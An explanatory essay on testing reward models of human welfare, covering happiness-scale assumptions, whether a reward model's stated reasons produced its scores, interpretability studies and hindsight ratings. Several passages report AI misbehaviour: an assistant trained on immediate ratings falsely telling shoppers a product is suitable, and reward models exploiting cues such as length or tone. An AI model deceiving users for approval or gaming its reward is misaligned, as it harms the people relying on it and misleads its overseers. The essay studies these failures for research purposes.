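Surveys ask people how happy or satisfied they are instead of relying on their choices. Averaging the answers requires assuming that each step on the scale represents the same amount of happiness and that a given answer means the same thing from different people.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness are so strict that real data are unlikely ever to meet them. They reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of research by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. Their tests also consistently rejected the assumption that different people translate happiness into answers in the same way.

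An American example shows how a reversal works. As national income rose between 1973 and 2006, fewer people said they were "very happy", but fewer also said they were "not too happy". Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, calculated that for every 5.35 percentage points that left the top answer, 2.54 left the bottom one. Both groups moved to "pretty happy" in the middle. The change in average happiness is therefore proportional to

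$$2.54\times(\text{bottom step})-5.35\times(\text{top step})$$

Americans became less happy on average if the steps are equal, but happier if the bottom step is more than about 2.1 times the size of the top step.

Kaiser and Vendrik replied that most reversals need a much more distorted scale than this. In German data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined. In the American case, no spacing of the three answers produced a statistically significant rise in happiness. Bond and Lang had found one, but their method also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer, which Kaiser and Vendrik consider speculative. Their reply covers only the first assumption, because they explicitly set aside differences in how people use the scale.

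Kaiser and Lepinteur later tested how people space the answers in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025). They asked British and American participants to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart the answers had seemed when they rated their own lives. The average unevenness was about 0.17, on a measure where 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but it is more than half the roughly 0.3 that randomly placed numbers would give. Careless placement may account for some of the unevenness. Three other methods gave similar results.

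They then re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on well-being, which contained more than 28,000 estimates. About 25% of the results changed direction under some plausible spacing, and about 60% did when any spacing that kept the answers in order was allowed. Comparisons of size were much more fragile. The effects of unemployment and income mostly kept their direction, but the amount of income needed to make up for unemployment varied a great deal. A reward model that learns from ratings may therefore be right that both a job and a higher income are good for someone, but badly wrong about which to choose when they conflict.

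In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) proposed using response times to fill the gap, reasoning that people answer faster when they feel more strongly. With this method, Benkert and colleagues found evidence against the idea that each extra unit of income brings more happiness than the last, but none against the usual view that it brings less. However, speed may be a poor guide to how much is at stake in pairwise comparisons, since a rater can probably spot a spelling mistake faster than a dangerous dose.

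*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measures differences in how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everybody. If one person rates the brightness of a picture 6 and another rates the same picture 8, they are probably using the scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 online workers. These differences varied with demographic characteristics, and the researchers developed a way to adjust for them.

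Such an adjustment could improve a reward model trained on ratings, especially if one group habitually gives higher numbers than another. The adjustment assumes that people have the same habits when describing private feelings as when describing public facts. That is a reasonable guess, but no picture can show Ann and Ben the same amount of happiness so that their ratings can be compared.

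## Whether the reasons given for a score produced it

Suppose a reward model scores the frank reply to the novelist higher and generates the explanation that it will help her fix the second half of her book. That reason is sensible, but the model may have scored the reply higher because it was longer, and would have generated an equally sensible reason for the other reply if that one had scored higher. This would be rationalisation in the third sense, where the reasons given for a verdict did not produce it, even if the verdict is correct.

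Whether the stated reason produced the score matters most when the model scores other replies. If length produced the score, the model will score a long, flattering reply above a short, frank one, and a developer could not predict this from the written reason. A developer who trusts the model more after confirming that the reason is true has learned nothing about how it will score other replies.

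Most reward models output only a number, so this problem arises mainly for generative reward models, which write a critique before their verdict, and for models that add up separately labelled scores. Researchers have studied both almost entirely on preferences between AI answers, not on welfare judgements.

### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

One way to look for bad reasons is to compare a model's reasons with people's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's language model team, Qwen, does this using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared two AI answers and explained their choices in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, leaving out vague remarks and repetition, and the researchers kept explanations with three to seven points.

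Each language model under test then listed its own reasons, in order of importance, before giving a verdict. Another language model compared the two lists. It gave each of the expert's points a score from 0, if the model had missed it or mentioned it only in general terms, to 1, if the model had made the same point with the same evidence. Each of the model's reasons could match only one of the expert's points, so a single sweeping remark couldn't earn credit for several. If the expert made $n_k$ points about comparison $k$, and the best possible matching has a total score of $S_k$, then the model's rationale consistency over $N$ comparisons is

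$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The expert preferred answer B and made four points. Answer A never named the game, used hashtags and broke the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and made three of these points, so it scored 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". It hadn't checked the length of either answer and scored 0%.

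The same gap appeared across the whole dataset. o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

That figure is hard to interpret. A model can lose marks by giving a good reason that the expert didn't think of. The limit on how many reasons it may list can also lower its score. If it may list only five and the expert made seven points, a perfect list scores 5/7, or 71%. The natural benchmark would be how well one expert's reasons match another's, which could easily be far below 100%. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is more informative, because both models were scored against the same experts under the same rules.

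Wang and colleagues call the pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to an AI system that behaves well in training while hiding other aims. But o3-mini seems to have used a shortcut that often worked, and nothing in these results suggests that it was hiding anything.

Training can encourage such shortcuts. When the researchers rewarded a model only for matching the experts' verdicts, its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they required both a correct verdict and matching reasons, consistency rose to 37%, and the model learned to give correct verdicts just as well. On a separate benchmark of difficult comparisons, it got 82% right instead of 76%. This suggests that its reasons had some influence on its verdicts, although the richer training could have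 improved the two separately.

When only the reasons were rewarded, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them. So a model can write its reasons first and still reach its verdict in some other way.

### Why a two-way choice rewards luck

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), another group at Alibaba, measured how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, they used comparisons from the same dataset and checked each model's critique against the human one. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% from a small open model trained to judge answers. In one example, a model correctly prefers one account of the French Revolution for its better structure, but describes both accounts as factually correct. The human critic preferred the same account because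 the other contained historical errors.

On mathematics problems, the same researchers almost never found a correct answer with invalid working. The main reason is the number of possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly in a share $s$ of cases and otherwise picks at random from $k$ possible answers. The share of its correct answers that are lucky is then

$$\frac{(1-s)/k}{s+(1-s)/k}$$

If the model reasons soundly on 60% of questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 80% right when there are two possible answers, and a quarter of its correct answers are luck. If there are 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one correct answer in 1,000 is luck. Developers who train models on mathematics often discard true-or-false questions for this reason, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer.

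Wang and colleagues think nobody can do the same for reward models, because comparing two answers is essential to the task. But raters can also rank several outcomes. Five outcomes have 120 possible orders, so with $s=0.6$ only about half a percent of correct rankings would be due to luck. A model could still get the order right by using a shortcut, such as length, but pure guessing would be much easier to detect.

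The percentages of flawed critiques are approximate. The researchers checked their measure on only 49 hand-labelled critiques, and the version that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the critiques' main points was correct about 92% of the time. Gemini also helped assess its own critiques, which may partly explain why it had the lowest percentage.

A critique can also be flawed and still give the reason that produced the verdict. The model that preferred the better-structured history may have chosen it for its structure, which would be a poor reason but not a rationalisation. Conversely, a model trained on millions of human explanations can write the reasons an expert would give, whatever produced its verdict, and would score well in both studies.

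### People invent reasons too

Both studies use human explanations as the standard, and people aren't always right about why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people examined four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. To explain their choices, people described differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

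In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, secretly swapped some of the chosen faces for rejected ones, and asked them to explain their choices. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. For the rest, they gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues later found it in answers to moral questions, where people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

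Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of judgements that train reward models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. After the swap, the participant defended the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

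Participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their reasons, so the experiment partly tested memory for unfamiliar text. Some participants reported nothing odd but wrote justifications that described the answer they had originally chosen, so in a way they did remember it. The 91% doesn't measure how many ordinary labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work. The experiment doesn't show that people are usually wrong about their real choices, but it does show that they can readily justify a choice they didn't make, which is a good reason not to assume that a written explanation describes what happened.

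Language models can also accept a false account of their own choice. Wu asked 15 of them to choose between two answers and then told them, without any pressure, that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false account between 4% and 33% of the time. Much of this resistance came from rereading the reasoning in their first reply. When that reply gave a verdict without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Explicit pressure was far more effective. When the user correctly recalled the model's choice but argued for the other answer, the typical model gave way 91% of the time.

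Suppose raters tend to choose whichever reply to the novelist they read first. If the flattering reply comes first, they may say they chose it because it will give her confidence. A reward model that writes the same explanation agrees perfectly with the raters, but it has only reproduced their rationalisation. In the cherry pie example, a model that recommends the tart because the woman's lips once swelled gets no credit for that reason if the rater overlooked the swelling.

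A reason can also be good even if it didn't produce the verdict. The allergy makes the tart better for the woman whether a model chose the tart because of the allergy or by tossing a coin. How the model chose doesn't matter if we only want to know what she should eat, but it does if we want to rely on the model for someone else.

### Changing one feature

Developers can test whether a reason produced a score by changing the detail it refers to and scoring the case again. Suppose a model scores the tart 2 points above the pie, and the stated reason is the swelling. The developers delete the sentence about the swelling. If the pie now leads by 1 point, the sentence had moved the difference by 3 points in the direction consistent with the stated reason. If the tart still leads by 2, the sentence made no difference, and the stated reason is probably a rationalisation.

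The developers also need a control, because deleting any sentence shortens the description, which could itself change the scores. They could delete a sentence of the same length about the colour of her coat, which should leave the scores almost unchanged. A reason can also affect the scores even if deleting it alone doesn't change which option scores higher. If the description also mentions that a doctor has told her to avoid cherries, a model that responds to both facts may still score the tart higher when either is missing, so the developers would have to delete both. Researchers can run the same test on people by giving half the raters the description without the swelling.

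Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, offer three measures of what a reward model responds to, one of which uses such changes. They studied an open reward model trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 labelled each text for helpfulness, harmlessness and 17 other features, such as eloquence and a positive tone, that the model might have learned by accident.

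Their first measure, feature imprint, is the difference in score that goes with a feature when the other labelled features stay the same. In symbols, they fit

$$r(t)=\alpha+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t_\tau+\varepsilon$$

where $r(t)$ is the score of text $t$, $\alpha$ is a baseline for the prompt, $t_\tau$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta_\tau$ is the imprint of that feature, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. Before training on this dataset, the model gave harmless texts 0.85 points less than harmful ones. Afterwards it gave them 2.09 points more. The bonus for eloquence shrank from 1.40 to 0.81, so the training seems to have taught roughly what its designers intended.

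The imprint is still only a correlation. If harmless answers also tend to contain a stock phrase that nobody labelled, and the model rewards that phrase, the formula will attribute the reward to harmlessness.

Alignment resistance, the share of pairs on which the trained model disagrees with the raters, was 26%. Some of these disagreements are probably errors by the raters, or not errors by either side. On pairs where the model disagreed with the raters both before and after training, GPT-4's labels matched the raters' in only 34% of cases, compared with 86% on pairs where the model agreed with them both times. Many pairs also contained options that were nearly indistinguishable.

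For the third measure, robustness, the researchers had a small language model rewrite about 1,600 pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the model would switch to the rejected answer rose by 13% if the preferred answer became less positive, and by 12% if the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small, but they suggest that tone influences the model's choices, and a critique would be unlikely to mention tone as a reason. The rewriting often changed several features at once, so it is a less clean test than deleting one sentence.

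### Separating values from surface features

Sometimes a good reason and a bad one predict the same choices. If the frank replies in a dataset are also the short ones, a model that picks them might be responding to either their frankness or their brevity. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by first tying a value to a surface feature and then separating the two.

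In one example, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI tools for legal work. The chosen tool always avoids harming people and adapts to the user. The rejected tool always corrects its past mistakes and behaves the same way with everyone. After seeing up to 40 such choices, a language model must predict the user's next one, but now the tool that avoids harm is the one that never adapts. The model has followed the value if it predicts that the user will choose this tool, and the surface feature if it predicts the other.

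Nine language models each received about 12,000 of these questions. They followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model was below 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. As expected, seeing 40 examples instead of a handful made almost no difference, because each additional example supports both explanations equally. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the rate to 33%.

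The other 70% are not necessarily errors, since a user who has always chosen adaptive tools may simply like adaptive tools. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value is not always the reasonable answer. They checked that people could tell which option expressed which value, and 91% of participants' predictions matched the intended option. But these participants knew which value the user held, so the check doesn't show how often people would infer the value from examples. The test also used language models that read the choices in a prompt, and reward models trained on thousands of such choices might behave differently.

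When the models reasoned in writing before answering, they followed the value even less, 25% of the time, and their reasoning often mentioned the surface feature. This is some evidence against rationalisation in this case, because the models apparently wrote down the superficial grounds on which they chose.

The design would suit a reward model of welfare. Developers could train it on pairs of replies to people like the novelist, in which the shorter reply is always better for the person. They would then test it on pairs in which the long reply would help and the short one wouldn't. Each pair would have an agreed right answer, unlike in the tests of language models, provided that careful raters had judged the replies without regard to length. Developers could also add a few pairs like these to the training data and measure how many the model needs before it stops relying on length.

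### Scores with labelled parts

Some reward models show how their total score is calculated. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one called ArmoRM. It gives each answer 19 separate scores, or heads, with labels such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network sets the weight of each head based on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about weapons than in one about algebra. The final score is the weighted sum.

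If 60% of a high ArmoRM score came from length and only 40% from helpfulness, a developer would notice the problem and could change the weights. These reasons can't be invented afterwards, because the final score is their sum. ArmoRM also scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on.

But a head doesn't necessarily measure what its label names. Wang and colleagues found that most of the heads were strongly correlated with verbosity, so an answer could get a high helpfulness score partly by being long. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the average effect of length for answers like those in the dataset, but not necessarily for other kinds of answer.

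The label "helpfulness" on one of a reward model's heads can be tested with pairs of answers that people rate as very different in helpfulness but almost the same in everything else. The helpfulness head should score the more helpful answer higher, and should do so more reliably than the heads for safety or correctness. If another head does better, the label is misleading. Ordinary comparisons are a poor test because a more helpful answer is usually also more accurate and better written. A head labelled "helpfulness" could do well on them by measuring accuracy, or do badly despite measuring helpfulness perfectly if the raters chose for some other reason. The same test would apply to a model of welfare with heads for pleasure, knowledge and friendship, although raters may find it hard to describe two lives that differ only in friendship.

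The heads are the output of a large network whose inner workings are less transparent. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two methods of finding out which parts of the network matter, using ArmoRM and another reward model, Skywork, on about 695 pairs each. The first method reads off each part's contribution directly, since the final score is a sum of contributions from each part of each layer. The second method replaces what one part does when it processes the preferred answer with what it does for the rejected answer, and measures how much the final score changes.

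If the readings showed what caused the score, replacing the parts with the largest contributions would also have the largest effects. The average correlation between the ranking by contribution and the ranking by effect of replacement was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The readings were therefore useless as a guide to causes, and Skywork's tended slightly toward the reverse order.

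This is possible because the parts depend on one another. A part early in the network may add almost nothing to the score directly but supply information that later parts need. Another may add a lot, but other parts make up for it if it fails. Nadaf suggests that such redundancy is especially common in reward models because they produce only one number. One weakness of replacements is that they can put the network into a state that no real answer would cause. Still, the result suggests that an explanation may not show what a score depended on, even if it breaks the score into parts that add up exactly.

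### Every possible one-word answer

Tests that change one feature can find only what the researchers think to change. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limit by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text that a model can process. Some of the models had about 128,000 tokens and others had about 256,000.

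The models disagreed more than one might expect. One ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top, while another from the same developer put "freedom" first. Common words also tended to get higher scores than rare ones, though no one would give a word's frequency in English as a reason for calling something the greatest thing ever. After the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, this was still true of five of the ten models, and of eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

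Some models give words for gay people and Black people some of their lowest scores, alongside words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in the rejected answers in training data, because hateful messages mention these groups. If so, a model may have learned to penalise any mention of a group instead of hatred towards it. A critique would probably describe a low-scoring hateful message as harmful, which would be true even if the model had penalised only the mention of the group. The error would become visible when the model also gave a low score to a kind message about the same group.

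The researchers then compared the models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they ranked higher. The average correlation, measured as the share of pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked oppositely, was 0.29. Ignoring ties, the models and the public therefore agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, while two models typically agreed with each other on about 78%. "Black people" came about 203rd in the public's ranking of more than 7,000 things and 6,591st in the models' average ranking. The website's users may not represent people in general, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

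One-word answers are unusual inputs for a reward model, so its scores for them may reveal little about how it scores a paragraph. The scores were also ratings of how well a word answered the question, rather than welfare judgements about the thing it named. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, as they should, and fragments of computer code scored badly on both questions. The method is useful because it can reveal influences that no one suspected, which researchers can then test in longer answers.

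### What would count as evidence of rationalisation

Suppose a model has recommended the tart in 100 different cases and each time cited an allergy. Developers write down in advance that, if the allergies produced these verdicts, removing them should change most of the verdicts, while removing an irrelevant detail of the same length should change very few. If 80 verdicts change in the first test and 5 in the second, the allergies determined most of the verdicts. If 10 change in the first and 8 in the second, the allergies the model cited almost certainly had little effect on its verdicts.

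Evidence for rationalisation is stronger when it also identifies the real cause. If the verdicts stay the same when the developers remove the allergies but flip when they lengthen the description of the pie, length was probably responsible. A system trained to earn high scores may learn to exploit such a cue even if the developers haven't noticed it.

With generative reward models, developers can also edit the critique while leaving the case unchanged. For example, they can replace a sentence about the allergy with one about the woman's love of cherries, then let the model finish. If it still recommends the tart, the verdict doesn't depend much on the critique. If it switches to the pie, the critique has some influence, though the model may simply follow whatever its own text contains, as DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do when Wu misreported its choice.

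Good predictions also count against rationalisation, but less strongly. The criteria that people wrote for OpenAI's CoVal predicted new rankings. Invented reasons would do this only if they happened to match what people cared about, but that can easily happen. Someone who dislikes an answer's smug tone may complain that it is one-sided, and if smug answers are usually one-sided, the complaint will predict their future choices quite well.

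A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong about welfare. If its stated reason for scoring flattery higher is that flattery will keep the novelist writing, and its verdict changes whenever a description makes clear that she will carry on regardless, then that reason did produce the verdict. But flattery may not actually keep her writing.

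## Tests that use later reports, behaviour and optimisation

Developers could find out whether flattery keeps the novelist writing by waiting a year, then asking her how good the reply was for her or checking whether she has started another book. Unlike more first impressions, this evidence could expose a mistake that all the raters share. Interpreting it would still take judgement, since giving up may be best for someone who hates writing.

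### Ratings before and after the consequences

A rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the person expects to happen next, and the AI's answer can change that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the assistant can see which of three products have it. The assistant can get a good rating by saying a product is suitable when it isn't.

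The researchers trained one version of the assistant on ratings given right after the conversation and another on hindsight ratings, given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. A language model played the customers and raters during training. Two hundred real people then tried the assistants, half using each version. They rated the assistant, found out whether anything they had bought was suitable, and rated the assistant again.

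| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate reflects how often buyers chose to return the product. Utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. With the first assistant, the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. Yet people rated the two assistants almost the same before the outcome, so a test on immediate ratings would have missed the problem.

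This evidence is about approval, and the two assistants learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a reward model on immediate ratings. The simulated customers' ratings rose during training while their utility fell.

Hindsight ratings test informed judgement, one of the four standards of error, because customers give them after learning a relevant fact. The results still depend on the researchers' decision about what the customers needed. Participants were buying for an invented person and never had to live with the television, whereas a real buyer might discover that 8K makes no difference to them.

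Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes are good enough for training even if they are sometimes wrong, because the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes as long as its answer can't influence the simulation. This is a good argument about incentives, but testing a reward model requires accurate outcomes. Although a program can look up a television's resolution in a table, it can't look up whether flattery keeps novelists writing. A language model asked to imagine a novelist's next year might well repeat the common opinion that the test is meant to check.

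Researchers who follow up real people see only what happened after the reply each person received. If the novelist stops writing after a flattering reply, they can't tell whether a frank one would have kept her going. They would have to give many writers either a flattering or a frank reply at random and compare the two groups. This would show which kind of reply is better on average, but not which is better for the novelist.

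### Which later report to believe

People who judge options for their own lives are often predicting how they will feel. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people in Australia predict their feelings for the coming week on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then reported how they felt up to nine times a day, and looked back over the whole week at the end. The averages were:

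| | Forecast | In the moment | Looking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 46.7 | 43.4 | 48.9 |
| Negative feelings | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.6 |

The forecasts of negative feelings were 16 points higher than reports in the moment, but only 8 points higher than remembered feelings. The forecasts of positive feelings were about 3 points higher than reports in the moment and 2 points lower than remembered feelings. The size of an error, and perhaps its direction, therefore depends on which later report researchers choose as the standard.

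A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about AI training, describes the same gap after a trip to a theme park. Waiting in line took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. A hedonist should trust the reports made in the queue, while someone who thinks welfare depends on how people assess their own lives has more reason to trust the memory. Using a later report as evidence of welfare therefore requires a view of what welfare is, which we can't get from the data.

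A forecasting error that is the same for every option may not affect a reward model trained on comparisons. Someone who overestimates by 10 points how much they will enjoy both a party and a quiet evening will still choose the one they would enjoy more. But higher forecasts do need to go with better experiences. In Moeck and colleagues' study they did, but only weakly from one day to the next. When people forecast 10 points more positive feeling than usual for the next day, they reported on average 2.6 points more than usual during that day.

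Comparisons go wrong when people misjudge one option more than the other, which seems likely for large and lasting changes. Stutzer and Odermatt (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used survey data to compare the life satisfaction that people predicted soon after events such as widowhood, disability, unemployment, marriage or divorce with what the same people reported five years later. The predictions contained systematic errors. After widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, at least part of the error seemed to come from people not foreseeing how much they would adapt. If people adapt more to one outcome than to another, a rater who ignores adaptation may rank the two outcomes wrongly.

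People don't always overestimate how strongly they will feel. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) points out that some studies find overestimates, others underestimates, and others accurate forecasts. Some of the overestimates may also come from the questions studies ask. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (2022) describes an argument by Levine and colleagues that people predict their feelings about an event quite well, but that many studies lead them to overestimate how strongly they will feel in general. So developers can't correct raters' forecasts by subtracting a standard amount from each one.

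Adaptation can also make the later report less trustworthy. Suppose someone moves to a town where they have no friends, is miserable for a year, and after five years rates their life 7 out of 10. If their feelings really have recovered, a hedonist will say the early forecast of lasting misery was wrong. If friendship is good for people whether or not they miss it, the forecast may have been more accurate about their welfare than the later report.

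### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

Raters often judge strangers' lives, and an obvious check is to ask the strangers. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* applied this check to language models instead of raters. The same design would suit a reward model of welfare, although these models weren't reward models because they hadn't been trained on human comparisons to score outcomes.

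The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. They turned each person's answers into a short profile that included age, income, health, education, country and how free the person felt. Four language models used the profiles to predict how satisfied each person was with their life, from 0 to 10. The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to four-fifths of the survey's answers, while the language models had not been trained for the task.

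The language models were less accurate in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. They also missed most of the differences between countries. After the researchers adjusted for income, health and other personal circumstances, average satisfaction still ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. People in Mexico and Colombia were more satisfied than expected from their circumstances, while people in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe were less satisfied. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, even though every profile named the country.

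The four models were also wrong about which factors go with life satisfaction. Three of them predicted that more educated people would be clearly more satisfied, but education made little difference once the researchers had accounted for income, health and marriage. All four gave too little weight to people's sense of freedom. Satisfaction rose more steeply with income in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted almost the same slope in both.

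The researchers think the models relied partly on how people write about life satisfaction, especially in rich countries. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers, some of which linked hearing unicorn voices to higher satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. Three of the models also changed their predictions for people who befriended creatures that speak in riddles, or did other things the papers did not mention. The closer the wording of a description was to one of the two invented findings, the more the prediction moved in the direction of that finding.

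Correcting one error can affect other predictions. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction in Sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions, its errors there became smaller but didn't disappear. Its predictions also changed for Latin America, which the statement hadn't mentioned.

More raters might not have caught these mistakes, since most people may also believe that education leads to a satisfying life. A person's own report can show that this belief is wrong, so it comes closer to testing a model against welfare than a stranger's judgement does, although it still relies on that person's judgement of their own life. Benjamin and colleagues found differences in scale use, so some of the regional error may also lie in the reports instead of the predictions.

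Developers could avoid much of that difficulty by comparing each person only with themselves. They could give a reward model descriptions of one person's life in two different years and check whether it gives the higher score to the year in which that person reported being more satisfied. How the person uses the scale may change a little between surveys, but probably much less than it differs between two strangers in different countries.

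### Whether people leave

Satisfaction can't be observed directly, so one way to test whether ratings of it measure anything is to see whether they predict later events. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used decades of annual surveys from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, with about 700,000 observations. It tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health predicted whether they would move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital in the following year.

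They compared the single rating with a set of facts about each person, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. Across three countries and four kinds of event, the rating predicted better in nine of the 12 comparisons. Most of the margins were small, but it is still impressive that a rating someone makes up in a few seconds can match a dozen or so facts about their life. For moving house in Germany, the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the set of facts explained 8.9%. The rating's clearest advantage was for changing jobs in the United Kingdom, where it explained 4.4% and the facts explained 2.0%.

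People were also more likely to leave after a year in which they had been less satisfied than was usual for them, so the result doesn't just reflect gloomy people moving more often. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting.

Each step down the scale added roughly the same amount to the chance of leaving. This is some evidence that people space the steps fairly evenly, which Bond and Lang had questioned. It isn't proof, because an uneven scale would produce the same pattern if dissatisfaction affected leaving in an uneven way that cancelled out the spacing.

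Suppose a reward model scores descriptions of 1,000 people's jobs, and the people whose jobs score lowest are no more likely to quit than those whose jobs score highest. That would count against the model as a guide to welfare, unless the low-scored workers couldn't afford to leave. Using behaviour to test the model against welfare itself depends on judging that leaving a job is a sign of being badly off. People who leave are also predicting that their next job will be better, and they may be wrong, so the test still requires Hausman and McPherson's condition that people judge well what will serve them.

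Hospital admission is slightly different evidence, because a doctor or relative may make the decision, and it depends less on what the person wants than on whether they are ill. But the ratings did worst on this outcome, and did worse than the economic and social facts in two of the three countries.

Kaiser and Oswald don't know whether their results hold in poorer countries, where the language models' predictions of life satisfaction were least accurate and where an independent check on people's reports would be most useful.

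### Why optimisation finds rare errors

A test based on excellent evidence can still miss an error that affects few of the outcomes tested. However, developers search for the outcomes that a reward model scores highest rather than choosing outcomes at random, and the highest-scoring outcomes include the ones it overscores.

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of possible replies to the novelist correctly but badly overscores the other 1%, which falsely promise her a film deal. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a reply, so the model would get at least 98% of pairs right in a held-out test. But if developers generate $n$ replies and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of the $n$ is a false promise is

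$$1-0.99^n$$

| Replies generated | Chance of at least one false promise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

With 100 replies, the novelist will probably receive a false promise, because an overscored reply will usually rank first. This assumes that each reply independently has a 1% chance of being overscored. If all the errors occurred on 1% of prompts instead, generating 100 replies would cause this problem only on those prompts.

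Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes how often the assistant writes each kind of reply. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the assistant that maximises the training objective produces each reply $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is how often the starting model writes it, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Say honest replies are worth 0 and score 0, while false promises are worth −1 but score 5. The average error is then only 0.06 points. If $\beta=2$, false promises rise from 1% of replies to 11%. If $\beta=1$, they rise to 60%, and if $\beta=0.5$, to more than 99%.

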